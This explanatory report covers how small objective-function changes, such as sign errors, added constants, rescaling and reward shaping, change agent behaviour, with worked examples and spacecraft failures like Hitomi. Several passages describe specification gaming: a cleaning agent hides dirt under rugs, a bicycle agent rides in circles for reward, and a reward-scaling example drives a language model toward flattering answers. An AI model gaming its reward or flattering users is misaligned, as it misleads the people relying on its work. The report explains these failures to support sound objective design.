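# How small changes to an objective function, such as a sign error, alter agent behaviour

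## What an objective function is and what counts as a small change

An objective function is the rule in an agent's code that assigns a number to outcomes or actions. The agent's program picks whatever makes that number large, or small if the number measures something unwanted. Engineers use objective functions to specify what they want from controllers, game players, planners and learning systems. The program has no access to the designer's intent beyond this number, so a slip in the rule, such as a plus where a minus belongs, can change what the agent does. Some slips have no effect, while others reverse the agent's behaviour or make it look erratic even though nothing in the code is random.

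In this report, "agent" has the meaning Russell and Norvig (1995) give it in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook: anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors such as motors, valves or a screen. An agent in this sense need not have a mind. The term covers refinery controllers, medical diagnosis programs and even a clock, which they treat as a degenerate case because it perceives nothing.

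### How a programmed agent chooses

The simplest programmed agents contain no objective function. A driving program might contain the rule "if the car in front is braking, brake". The designer worked out the right response beforehand and wrote down only that response. Other programs work out the response themselves by predicting what each available action would lead to, scoring the predicted outcomes, and taking the action whose outcome scores best.

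```
for each option a:
    score[a] = objective(predict(a))
do the option with the highest score
```

An objective that scores whole outcomes is usually called a utility function. Russell and Norvig explain why a bare goal such as "reach the airport" falls short. Some routes to the airport are faster and others are safer, and the goal doesn't specify how much safety to trade for speed. It also gives no way to weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one. A utility function allows both comparisons, because the program can multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results.

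Suppose a taxi program gives 10 points to a prompt arrival, 5 to a late one and −50 to a crash. The fast road has a 90% chance of a prompt arrival and a 10% chance of a crash, so it scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The slow road always means a late arrival, which scores 5, so the program takes the slow road.

### Rewards that arrive over time

Many agents act over and over, and their designers find it easier to score each step than each complete history. A reward function gives a number to each state or action as it comes, and the return adds these numbers up. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on agents that learn from rewards, mostly use a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

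G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, discounting keeps the sum finite even when a task never ends. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) adds that γ = 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance that the task ends after each step.

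A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return under a given reward function. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent keeps returning to a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 at once and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 at once and 2 on the way back. With a discount factor of γ, always going left has a return of 1/(1 − γ²), and always going right has a return of 2γ/(1 − γ²). Left is therefore optimal when γ is below one half, and right when γ is above it. At exactly one half the two are tied, so the objective gives no reason to choose either.

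### Programmed agents and learning agents

A programmed agent computes its action from a written objective or rule. A learning agent starts without a finished policy, and feedback alters its policy until the agent scores well. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book, Sutton and Barto stress that such a learner has to discover by trial which actions bring reward, without being told which to take. The reward is the main basis for changing its policy.

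The change itself follows a formula, the update rule. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a classroom tool that displays one common update rule at every step with the numbers filled in:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return from taking action a in situation s. r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In Jueng's tool, α starts at 0.3. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the update includes no estimate of later rewards. An estimate that began at 0 rises to 3 after the first success, 5.1 after the second and 6.57 after the third, gradually approaching 10.

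The difference between the two designs affects debugging. In a programmed agent, the faulty line runs at every decision, so correcting it fixes the next decision. In a learning agent, the reward code runs during training and shapes the stored estimates or network weights. The finished agent may contain no objective function, and correcting the reward code afterwards doesn't change its behaviour until it trains again. A learning agent can also have a sign error in its update rule.

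Developers train language models in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to increase the reward model's score minus β times a KL penalty, which grows as the language model moves away from the model it started as. Even in this short objective, a developer has to enter the weight β and the minus sign correctly. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier instead of a reward model. A verifier is a program, such as a set of unit tests, that marks an answer right or wrong.

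### Intended and coded objectives

The intended objective is the quantity the designer wants the agent to maximize, and the coded objective is the quantity the program actually scores. Misspecification here means any difference between the two.

Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a reward that fails to preserve the order of preference in the true objective. This is reasonable because a difference that leaves every ranking unchanged is often harmless. But when outcomes depend on chance, a difference can change behaviour without changing their ranking, and the wider definition covers such cases. If the taxi's crash scores −30 instead of −50, the crash is still the worst outcome and the prompt arrival still the best, but the fast road's average score rises to 6 and the program takes it.

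The coded objective is often something easier to measure than the intended one. Russell and Norvig warn that a cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it picks up might carry in a fresh load each morning to clean up. The owner cares about how clean the floor is, which is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent on a small version of this problem. The room has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can drop a rug over it. The coded reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells, excluding the bin, that do not look dirty, while the intended objective counts deliveries to the bin. After 500 training episodes the agent scored 23 on the sensor and 0 on deliveries, having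 covered two patches with rugs. The sensor score somewhat overstates what the agent achieved, because an untouched room already scores 20 and the maximum is 24. Osei trained on a single layout, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often. A comparison of two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts is perhaps more informative, because it shows that the coded reward hardly distinguishes delivering dirt, which the designer wanted, from hiding it, which the designer wanted to prevent. The policy that always hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 deliveries, while the one that always delivered it averaged 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries.

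The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "value alignment problem" for the task of making a machine's objective agree with people's true preferences. In a laboratory, researchers can easily fix a wrong objective by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. But a system already deployed in the world may do harm before anyone can correct it.

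### Telling a wrong objective from other faults

Bad behaviour does not prove that the objective is wrong, because the three lines of pseudocode above can fail in three places. The function `objective` may score the wrong quantity. The function `predict` may be mistaken about what an action leads to. Or the loop may search too weakly to reach the best option.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sort accidents in a similar way. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". An agent with a correct objective would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but can still cause accidents because of poor data or too crude a model. Better prediction and more search help when the objective is right, but they don't correct a wrong objective and may make the agent better at exploiting it.

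Incomplete search is normal in any problem of realistic size. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Practical agents use approximations, so their behaviour reflects both the objective and the incomplete search.

Two agents can behave alike for opposite reasons. In Jueng's tool, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to a goal worth 10, and falling into a pit normally gives a reward of −10. When the pit's reward is changed to +5, the trained agent enters pits, although this is not the optimal policy. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 for each ordinary step, the eight-step walk to the goal has a return of 6.38, while the nearest pit, four steps away, yields about 4.0. The agent has found the nearby pit but has not explored enough to learn that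 the distant goal is better. When the pit's reward is +20, the nearest pit yields about 16.9, so entering it is the optimal policy and more exploration would not lead the agent away from it.

Jueng's test is to compute the optimal policy for the coded objective and compare the agent's behaviour with it. This works in an environment with 25 cells, but nobody can compute the optimal policy for backgammon or a language model, so the diagnosis in those cases depends on judgement.

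### Small in code, in score and in behaviour

People who call a change to an objective "small" may have different measurements in mind.

A change's size in code is the number of characters someone would have to edit. Its size in score is the numerical gap between the coded and intended objectives. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) measures this gap as the largest difference between two reward functions across all situations and actions. Its size in behaviour is how often the agent acts differently, for instance the share of situations in which its choice changes.

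A change to an objective function can be small in the code or in the scores and still have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose the taxi program has a third option, driving into a wall, which scores −50, while the slow road scores 5 and the fast one 4. A minus sign in front of the whole objective changes these scores to 50, −5 and −4. This reverses every preference, so a program that used to take the best option now takes the worst, driving into the wall. The edit is one character long, and the change in scores can be tiny too. If all the scores had first been divided by a million, the minus sign would move each by at most a ten-thousandth and still reverse every preference. Conversely, an engineer can rewrite a thousand lines of scoring code without changing any of the program's choices.

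Xu restates the standard result that if two reward functions never differ by more than some amount, the best achievable returns under them differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100. The best achievable returns therefore change smoothly as rewards change, but the choice of action can still jump. When two actions score almost the same, a tiny change in reward can determine which one scores higher.

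A change in behaviour is also different from damage. Damage is measured by value loss, which is the intended return lost when the agent follows the policy that is best for the coded objective. If the correct penalty for a taxi crash is 41, the slow road scores 5 and the fast road scores 4.9, so the agent should take the slow road. If the code has 39 instead, the fast road scores 5.1 and the agent takes it on every trip. Its behaviour has changed completely, but it loses only 0.1 points per trip by the intended measure.

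*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that include some of a state's long-run value, so the agent is rewarded for reaching a good position as well as for achieving something. The paper describes a simple environment in which mixing in even a little of this value leads to severe misalignment.

### The kinds of change

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) divides misspecified rewards into three kinds. Some give the right concerns the wrong relative weights, some use the wrong measure for a concern, and some measure a concern over too narrow a domain. A city makes the third mistake if it monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A finer list is more useful for programming errors: an added constant, a changed scale, a flipped sign, a wrong weight, a missing term and an occasional wrong score. The original taxi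 problem, with its two roads and a score of −50 for a crash, is enough to test all six.

| Change to the coded objective | Fast road | Slow road | Road taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | Slow |
| Constant: add 3 to every outcome | 7 | 8 | Slow |
| Scale: multiply every outcome by 100 | 400 | 500 | Slow |
| Sign of the whole objective | −4 | −5 | Fast |
| Sign of the crash term only | 14 | 5 | Fast |
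| Weight: crash scored at −30 | 6 | 5 | Fast |
| Missing term: crash scored at 0 | 9 | 5 | Fast |
| Occasional wrong score: crash scored at 0 on one trip in twenty | 4, or 9 on that trip | 5 | Slow, or fast on that trip |

The constant and the scale don't affect the agent's choice here because each trip involves only one decision, but a constant can matter when the agent's actions determine how long a task lasts. Slight numerical changes can also matter. In Gao's small grid world, changing the penalty for each step by a couple of hundredths of a point can change a robot's best move.

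The last row depends on the kind of agent. The programmed taxi acts on whatever score it computes that day, so it takes the fast, dangerous road one time in twenty, and a passenger who could not see the scores might well think its choices were random. A learning agent that averaged the same faulty scores over many trips would value a crash at −47.5 and the fast road at 4.25, so it would always take the slow road.

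## Changes that leave behaviour alone, and constants that do not

The taxi program stayed on the slow road when its designer added 3 points to every outcome, and again when every score grew a hundredfold. The same holds for any agent that makes a single choice by comparing expected utilities, and the proof takes one line. Suppose an action leads to outcomes with utilities U and probabilities p, and a programmer replaces each U with xU + y. The action's expected utility becomes

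Σ p(xU + y) = x Σ pU + y

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every action's score grows by the same factor x and shifts by the same amount y. If x is positive, the best action stays the best. If x is negative, the order reverses, as it did for the taxi that drove into the wall, though a learning agent can respond to a flipped sign in more complicated ways.

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency, the expected value of some utility function represents them. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences in this way can be obtained from the first by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant. The zero point and unit of utility are therefore conventions, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

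The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can affect which action is best, even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities become 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Linearly rescaling the original utilities to run from 2 to 8 would have kept the middle one at 5 and left the decision unchanged. The decision changes because the middle utility is 4 instead.

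### Constants in a task that never ends

If a task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. With c = 2 and γ = 0.95, every policy gains exactly 40 points, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Adding a constant to every reward may change what an agent learns, even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a learner might start with all its estimates at 0 and always pick the action with the highest estimate. It has two actions, worth 1 and 2 points a step. If it tries the first action first, that estimate rises above 0, and the learner never tries the better one. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The first action's estimate then drops below 0, so the learner tries the second action and finds the optimal policy. Designers usually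 add some random exploration, which makes the difference smaller.

### Rewards for progress

Designers often want to add more than a constant. If the only reward is at a distant goal, a learner may wander for a very long time before finding it, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent gained reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned rewards on the part of each circle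 where it approached the goal and was not punished on the rest. In code, a mistake of this kind can be as small as writing `max(0, progress)` instead of `progress`.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move loses 1 point, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight to the goal returns 97. If the designer adds 3 points for each of the three moves towards the last position, the direct route returns 106, but a move forward followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. A thousand such round trips before finishing add 1,000 points, far more than reaching the goal does. Subtracting 3 points for each move back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points again.

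Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The designer may choose any potentials at all, even foolish ones, and the optimal policy will not change. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an endless run through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

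[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The remainder depends only on where the run began, which no action can change. Klassen's slides contain a proof of the same result that works one action at a time. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of those actions stays the same. A nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

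If a programmer forgets the γ in the formula and writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials no longer cancel completely, and each visit to a situation adds a net reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s), discounted like any other. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 1 point for every step it spends in a situation with a potential of 100. If the penalty for an ordinary step is smaller than that, the agent may do best to wait near the goal without entering it.

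Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A designer who does know the environment has more freedom. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of three edits turns one into the other. The edits are multiplying by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to each of two rooms half the time, the rewards for reaching them can be 4 and 6 or 0 and 10.

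This last edit also allows any reward for a transition that never happens, so a typing error there has no effect on behaviour. If only the optimal policy has to stay the same, a programmer can also lower the reward of an action that was never optimal by any amount. These edits are harmless only while the environment stays the same. If a door that was always locked during testing is later unlocked, a wrong reward for going through it can change what the agent does.

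### Constants in a task that can end

The telescoping argument needs a run with no last step. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the sum for a run that stops after N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term depends on where the run stops, which the agent's actions do affect. In Grześ's example, an agent can leave by either of two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit scores 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent takes the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this does not solve the problem, because the same imbalance can occur one step before the exits. Setting the potential to 0 wherever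 a run stops does solve it, provided this includes runs that stop only because time is up.

Adding a constant c to the reward for each step causes the same trouble. Over N steps without discounting, it adds cN to the return, and the agent's actions help determine N. Suppose an exit worth 10 points is five steps away, each step gives a reward of -1, and the run lasts at most 100 steps. A programmer then adds 2 to the reward for each step, perhaps because positive numbers are easier to read on a graph.

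| Policy | Step reward −1 | Step reward +1 | Step reward +1, and 2 points for each step left after the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 5 | 15 | 205 |
| Never leave | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait, then leave on step 100 | −90 | 110 | 110 |

Before the edit, leaving at once is best. Afterwards, staying for the full 100 steps gives a total reward of 100, compared with 15 for leaving at once. An agent that can count its steps does even better by wandering for 95 steps and then walking straight to the exit.

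The last column shows why the change failed. The programmer meant to add 2 points to the reward for every step but added them only while the run lasted. An agent that left after five steps therefore received 0 instead of 2 for each of the other 95. If the agent also receives 2 points for each unused step, every policy gains exactly 200 points and the policies return to their original order.

Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Suppose a pit one step away ends the run with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 1 per step, the exit returns 5 and the pit returns −11. With a penalty of 7 per step, the exit returns −25 and the pit returns −17, so the agent's best policy is to jump into the pit.

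### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

A programmer can introduce such a constant without noticing, by choosing a formula whose output always has the same sign. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the method they studied, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. It gives each move a number D between 0 and 1, higher for moves that resemble the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on D.

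The two reward formulas in common use were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise as the agent's moves become more like the expert's, but they affect episode length differently because the usual code gives a reward of 0 once an episode has ended. Zero is the lowest possible reward under the first formula and the highest under the second, so agents trained with the first tend to keep an episode going, and agents trained with the second tend to cut it short.

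Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in an environment with a start, a middle and a goal, which the expert visits in that order. With the discriminator's ideal outputs, the first move earns about 0.3 and the move to the goal about 0.477. Going back from the middle to the start earns close to 0, since the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77. An imitating agent that goes back once and then repeats the route collects the first reward twice and returns about 1.06, more than the expert.

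Their experiments suggest that the sign of the reward can matter as much as what the discriminator has learned. They froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that it gave the same positive reward for every move and no information about the expert. They used it to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that receives a bonus for every step it stays upright. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outscored an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A moderate score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from its expert.

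The same formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to finish its task in as few frames as possible, even with 600 expert demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at 0. With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can produce rewards of either sign, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy moves. Agents therefore commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. This bias comes from the stage of training, not from a wrong constant in the code.

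### An ideal agent and its own death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that even an ideal agent can be sensitive to an arbitrary zero point. Their agent, AIμ, has an exact model of its environment and always follows the policy with the highest expected return. By "death" they mean only that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

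In one model of an agent that can die, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. Rewards stop at death, so an action that leads to certain death has a value of exactly 0, whatever the other rewards are. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, every action the agent might survive has a value below 0, so it chooses certain death whenever that is available.

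Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The designer can prevent this by modelling death as a state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the rest.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since they would give an agent a reason to destroy itself, instead of improving itself further, once it became capable enough. They concede that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The theorem is also about AIμ, which, unlike any agent that could be built, knows its environment from the start.

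AIXI is an ideal agent that has to learn how its environment works. Each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, because it could learn otherwise only by dying, and then it couldn't learn anything. Its estimated probability of death on the course it follows shrinks towards 0 even if the true risk is high. It may still expect to die from an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, and the sign of its rewards would still matter for that choice.

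### When a positive multiplier matters

Multiplying every reward by a positive number avoids these problems. The 0 that follows the end of a run stays 0, and every reward stays on the same side of it. But if the objective has a second term that isn't multiplied by the same number, scaling the rewards changes the balance between the two.

Language-model training is a common case, because the usual objective is the reward minus β times a KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by 10 and leaving the penalty alone has the same effect on the best policy as cutting β to a tenth. This is because dividing the whole new objective by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives the original reward minus β/10 times the penalty.

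The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(R/β), where p₀ is the answer's probability under the starting model and R is its reward. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and an accurate one 90% of the time, the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher, and β is 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the flattering answer.

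| Change to the reward | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Add 5 to both answers | 23% |
| Multiply by 3 | 69% |
| Multiply by 10 | 99.96% |

Adding the constant has no effect here because each answer receives exactly one reward, so the factor exp(5/β) cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This is the reverse of the task with an exit, where adding a constant changed the best policy but multiplying the reward by a positive number would not have.

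The same reasoning applies to agents rewarded for keeping their choices varied. Skalse and Abate describe a standard objective that adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the reward at each step. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving α, so the policy concentrates more on the highest-scoring actions. An engineer who rescales the rewards has to multiply α or β by the same number to keep the policy unchanged.

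## Sign errors in controllers, game players and other programmed agents

The taxi program drove into a wall because a minus sign reversed its whole objective. Most programmed agents also have plus or minus signs in other places. They may have one in the rule that corrects an error, or in the line of a game program that switches from one player's interests to the other's. A wrong sign there often reverses only part of the behaviour, which can be harder to notice than a complete reversal.

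### A feedback loop with the wrong sign

A feedback controller measures how far something is from its target and pushes it back in proportion to that error. Suppose an autopilot is off course by e degrees and at each step turns back by k times e, where k is called the gain.

new error = e − k × e = (1 − k) × e

With a gain of 0.5, the error halves at each step, so an error of 1 degree shrinks to about a thousandth of a degree in ten steps. If the programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, the error grows by half at each step and reaches about 58 degrees in ten steps.

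With the correct sign, any gain k between 0 and 2 eventually brings the error down, although above 1 the heading swings from side to side as it settles. With the wrong sign, no positive gain works. Lowering the gain to 0.01 only delays the 58-degree error from step 10 to about step 408, which an engineer who blamed the gain might mistake for progress. The direction of the error is a better clue to the cause. With the correct sign and a gain of 2.5, the error also reaches 58 degrees in ten steps, but it changes sides each time, whereas with the wrong sign it drifts steadily to one side.

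A short test can miss a sign error. When the heading error is zero, the correct and reversed controllers both do nothing. If the reversed one starts a thousandth of a degree off, it is still within 0.06 degrees after ten steps and doesn't pass 1 degree until step 18. Two sign errors can also cancel out. If a technician has wired the sensor backwards, the reversed autopilot steers correctly, and the fault appears only when someone fixes the sensor.

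### The loss of Hitomi

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi, an X-ray observatory, in February 2016. It cost JAXA ¥31 billion ($286 million), according to Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft* (2016). The satellite broke up on 26 March after a chain of faults. A sign error late in that chain contributed to the breakup, according to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

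The chain of events began with a false reading of Hitomi's rotation. The satellite's gyroscopes measured rotation quickly but drifted, so the control software estimated the drift using a star tracker, a camera that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. After Hitomi turned towards a new target, the star tracker probably dropped out while the estimate was still settling, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating. To stop the rotation, it changed the speed of the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a satellite by spinning the other way, and this set Hitomi rotating.

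The design let this continue for about six hours. When the star tracker recovered, the software rejected its reading because it differed from the calculated orientation by more than 1 degree. The designers had also decided against using the Sun sensor to detect a wrong orientation, because its narrow field of view might have triggered needless interruptions to observing. The magnetic devices that normally take momentum out of the wheels couldn't work properly in the wrong orientation. At the last contact, which ended at 10:04 Japanese time, the wheels were close to their limit. JAXA estimates that they reached it within minutes, and that the software then switched to a safe mode, which uses thrusters to stop any rotation and turn the solar panels towards the Sun.

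This was the first point at which the sign error mattered. The software used a thruster matrix to convert requests for torque, or turning force, into firing times. NASA Earth Observatory's *The Unplanned Roll*, about a different satellite, describes such a matrix as a record of how much torque each thruster gives. Hitomi's matrix had a row for each of four thrusters and six columns, for positive and negative torque about each of three axes.

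In late February Hitomi had extended a long bench carrying some of its instruments. This changed the spacecraft's balance, so the operations team prepared a new matrix. One software tool calculated the numbers and gave the six entries for negative torque a minus sign. A second tool, which prepared the numbers for upload, needed those six entries as positive numbers. The operator had used both tools before but had never done this job, and entered the six numbers with their minus signs.

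JAXA explains the result with a simplified matrix whose entries are all 0, 1 or −1. The software requests 100 units of negative torque about the Z axis, which thrusters 2 and 4 should provide.

| Thruster | Firing time, correct matrix | Firing time, faulty matrix | Faulty matrix after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

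A thruster can't fire for a negative time, so the numbers in the third column might have made the error noticeable. But to save fuel, the software then subtracted the smallest of the four firing times from all of them. Subtracting −100 adds 100, so the impossible command became an ordinary one to fire thrusters 1 and 3, which produce positive torque.

Requests for positive torque still worked, so the faulty matrix could stop a rotation in the negative direction. However, it sped up any rotation in the positive direction, and each increase in speed led the software to request more negative torque. An overshoot while stopping a negative rotation would have started the same runaway. A test that requested only positive torque would not have revealed the fault.

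JAXA's structural analysis suggests that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, roughly 25,000 times the false reading that began the chain. The estimated time of the break-up is about 10:37, half an hour after the switch to safe mode. No satellite data cover that half hour, so this part of the account relies on simulations and ground observations. The simulations reproduce the runaway spin when they use the faulty matrix.

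The team could have caught the error before upload. One operator asked another to run a simulator, but only verbally and without explaining that the new matrix needed checking. Nobody verified the result, and JAXA made no final check before ordering the upload on 28 February. The two tools had been built for experts during development and had no manual. According to JAXA's report, an operations system has to expect mistakes like this typing error because human error never falls to zero.

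Hitomi would not have entered safe mode that morning without the false rotation reading. With a correct matrix, safe mode should then have pointed the panels at the Sun and left the satellite waiting for instructions. The faulty matrix had been on board for almost four weeks, but it mattered only once something else had gone wrong. Sign errors in safe modes are a problem because these modes rarely run, and when they do, there may be little else left to save the spacecraft.

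### Panels that faced away from the Sun

Hitomi's error was inside a feedback loop, so each correction made the next one worse. When software issues a fixed command without measuring its effect, a wrong sign produces a fixed error, which can still be enough to lose a spacecraft if the command aims its solar panels.

NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe for mapping water on the Moon, a day after its launch in February 2025. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), which draws on the findings of NASA's review board, reports that the probe's software had pointed its solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun. The sign error arose because the panel motors turned clockwise for a positive angle, as their documentation specified, while the software defined each motor's axis as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, which made a positive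 angle anticlockwise (NASA, *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*, 2025).

Engineers at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had tested the motors and confirmed that they turned clockwise. They also noticed that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, and closed the issue with a note that the flight software would allow for it. But nobody tested the final software with the panels to see where they pointed. The software and the panels were each consistent with their own definitions, so only a test of the two together could have exposed the mismatch.

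As with Hitomi, the sign error combined with other faults to cause the loss. The board lists six root causes, including a wrong voltage limit that triggered unnecessary protective responses and a radio that was misconfigured after resets. The operators once corrected the panels' direction but didn't change the stored settings, so the next reset pointed the panels away from the Sun again. The board concluded that the team could have recovered from any single fault, given enough time.

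In May 1999, a sign error in the attitude control algorithm of TERRIERS, a small research satellite built largely by students at Boston University, left its solar panels pointing 160 degrees away from the Sun. The recovery team started with about 30 possible causes before narrowing them down to the sign error. By then the battery, designed to last eight hours between charges, was flat. The satellite had no power to receive new commands, although an engineer told Physics Today that the problem was trivial in the sense that a single successful upload would fix it (*Satellite's Plight Teaches Students Highs and Lows of Space Research*, 1999).

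### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler agents in *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments from 1984. Some of his vehicles have only two light sensors at the front, two wheels at the back, and a wire from each sensor to a wheel. An exciting wire makes the wheel turn faster when its sensor receives more light, and an inhibiting wire makes it turn more slowly. The wires can connect each sensor to the wheel on the same side or the opposite side.

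Suppose a vehicle's two wheels both turn at speed 5 in the dark. A lamp ahead and to the left gives a reading of 3 at the left sensor and 1 at the right. The wire from each sensor either adds its reading to a wheel's speed or subtracts it. The vehicle turns towards the side with the slower wheel.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Steering | Speed near the lamp | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
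| Same side, exciting | 8 | 6 | Away | Faster | Coward |
| Crossed, exciting | 6 | 8 | Towards | Faster | Aggressive |
| Same side, inhibiting | 2 | 4 | Towards | Slower | Loving |
| Crossed, inhibiting | 4 | 2 | Away | Slower | Exploring |

Changing the sign of the wires reverses the steering, and so does crossing them. Doing both leaves the steering unchanged but alters the speed, which depends only on whether the wires excite or inhibit. If a vehicle with exciting wires drives away from the lamp, its builder can make it approach by either crossing the wires or making them inhibiting. The first change makes the vehicle hit the lamp at speed, while the second makes it slow down and stop in front of the lamp.

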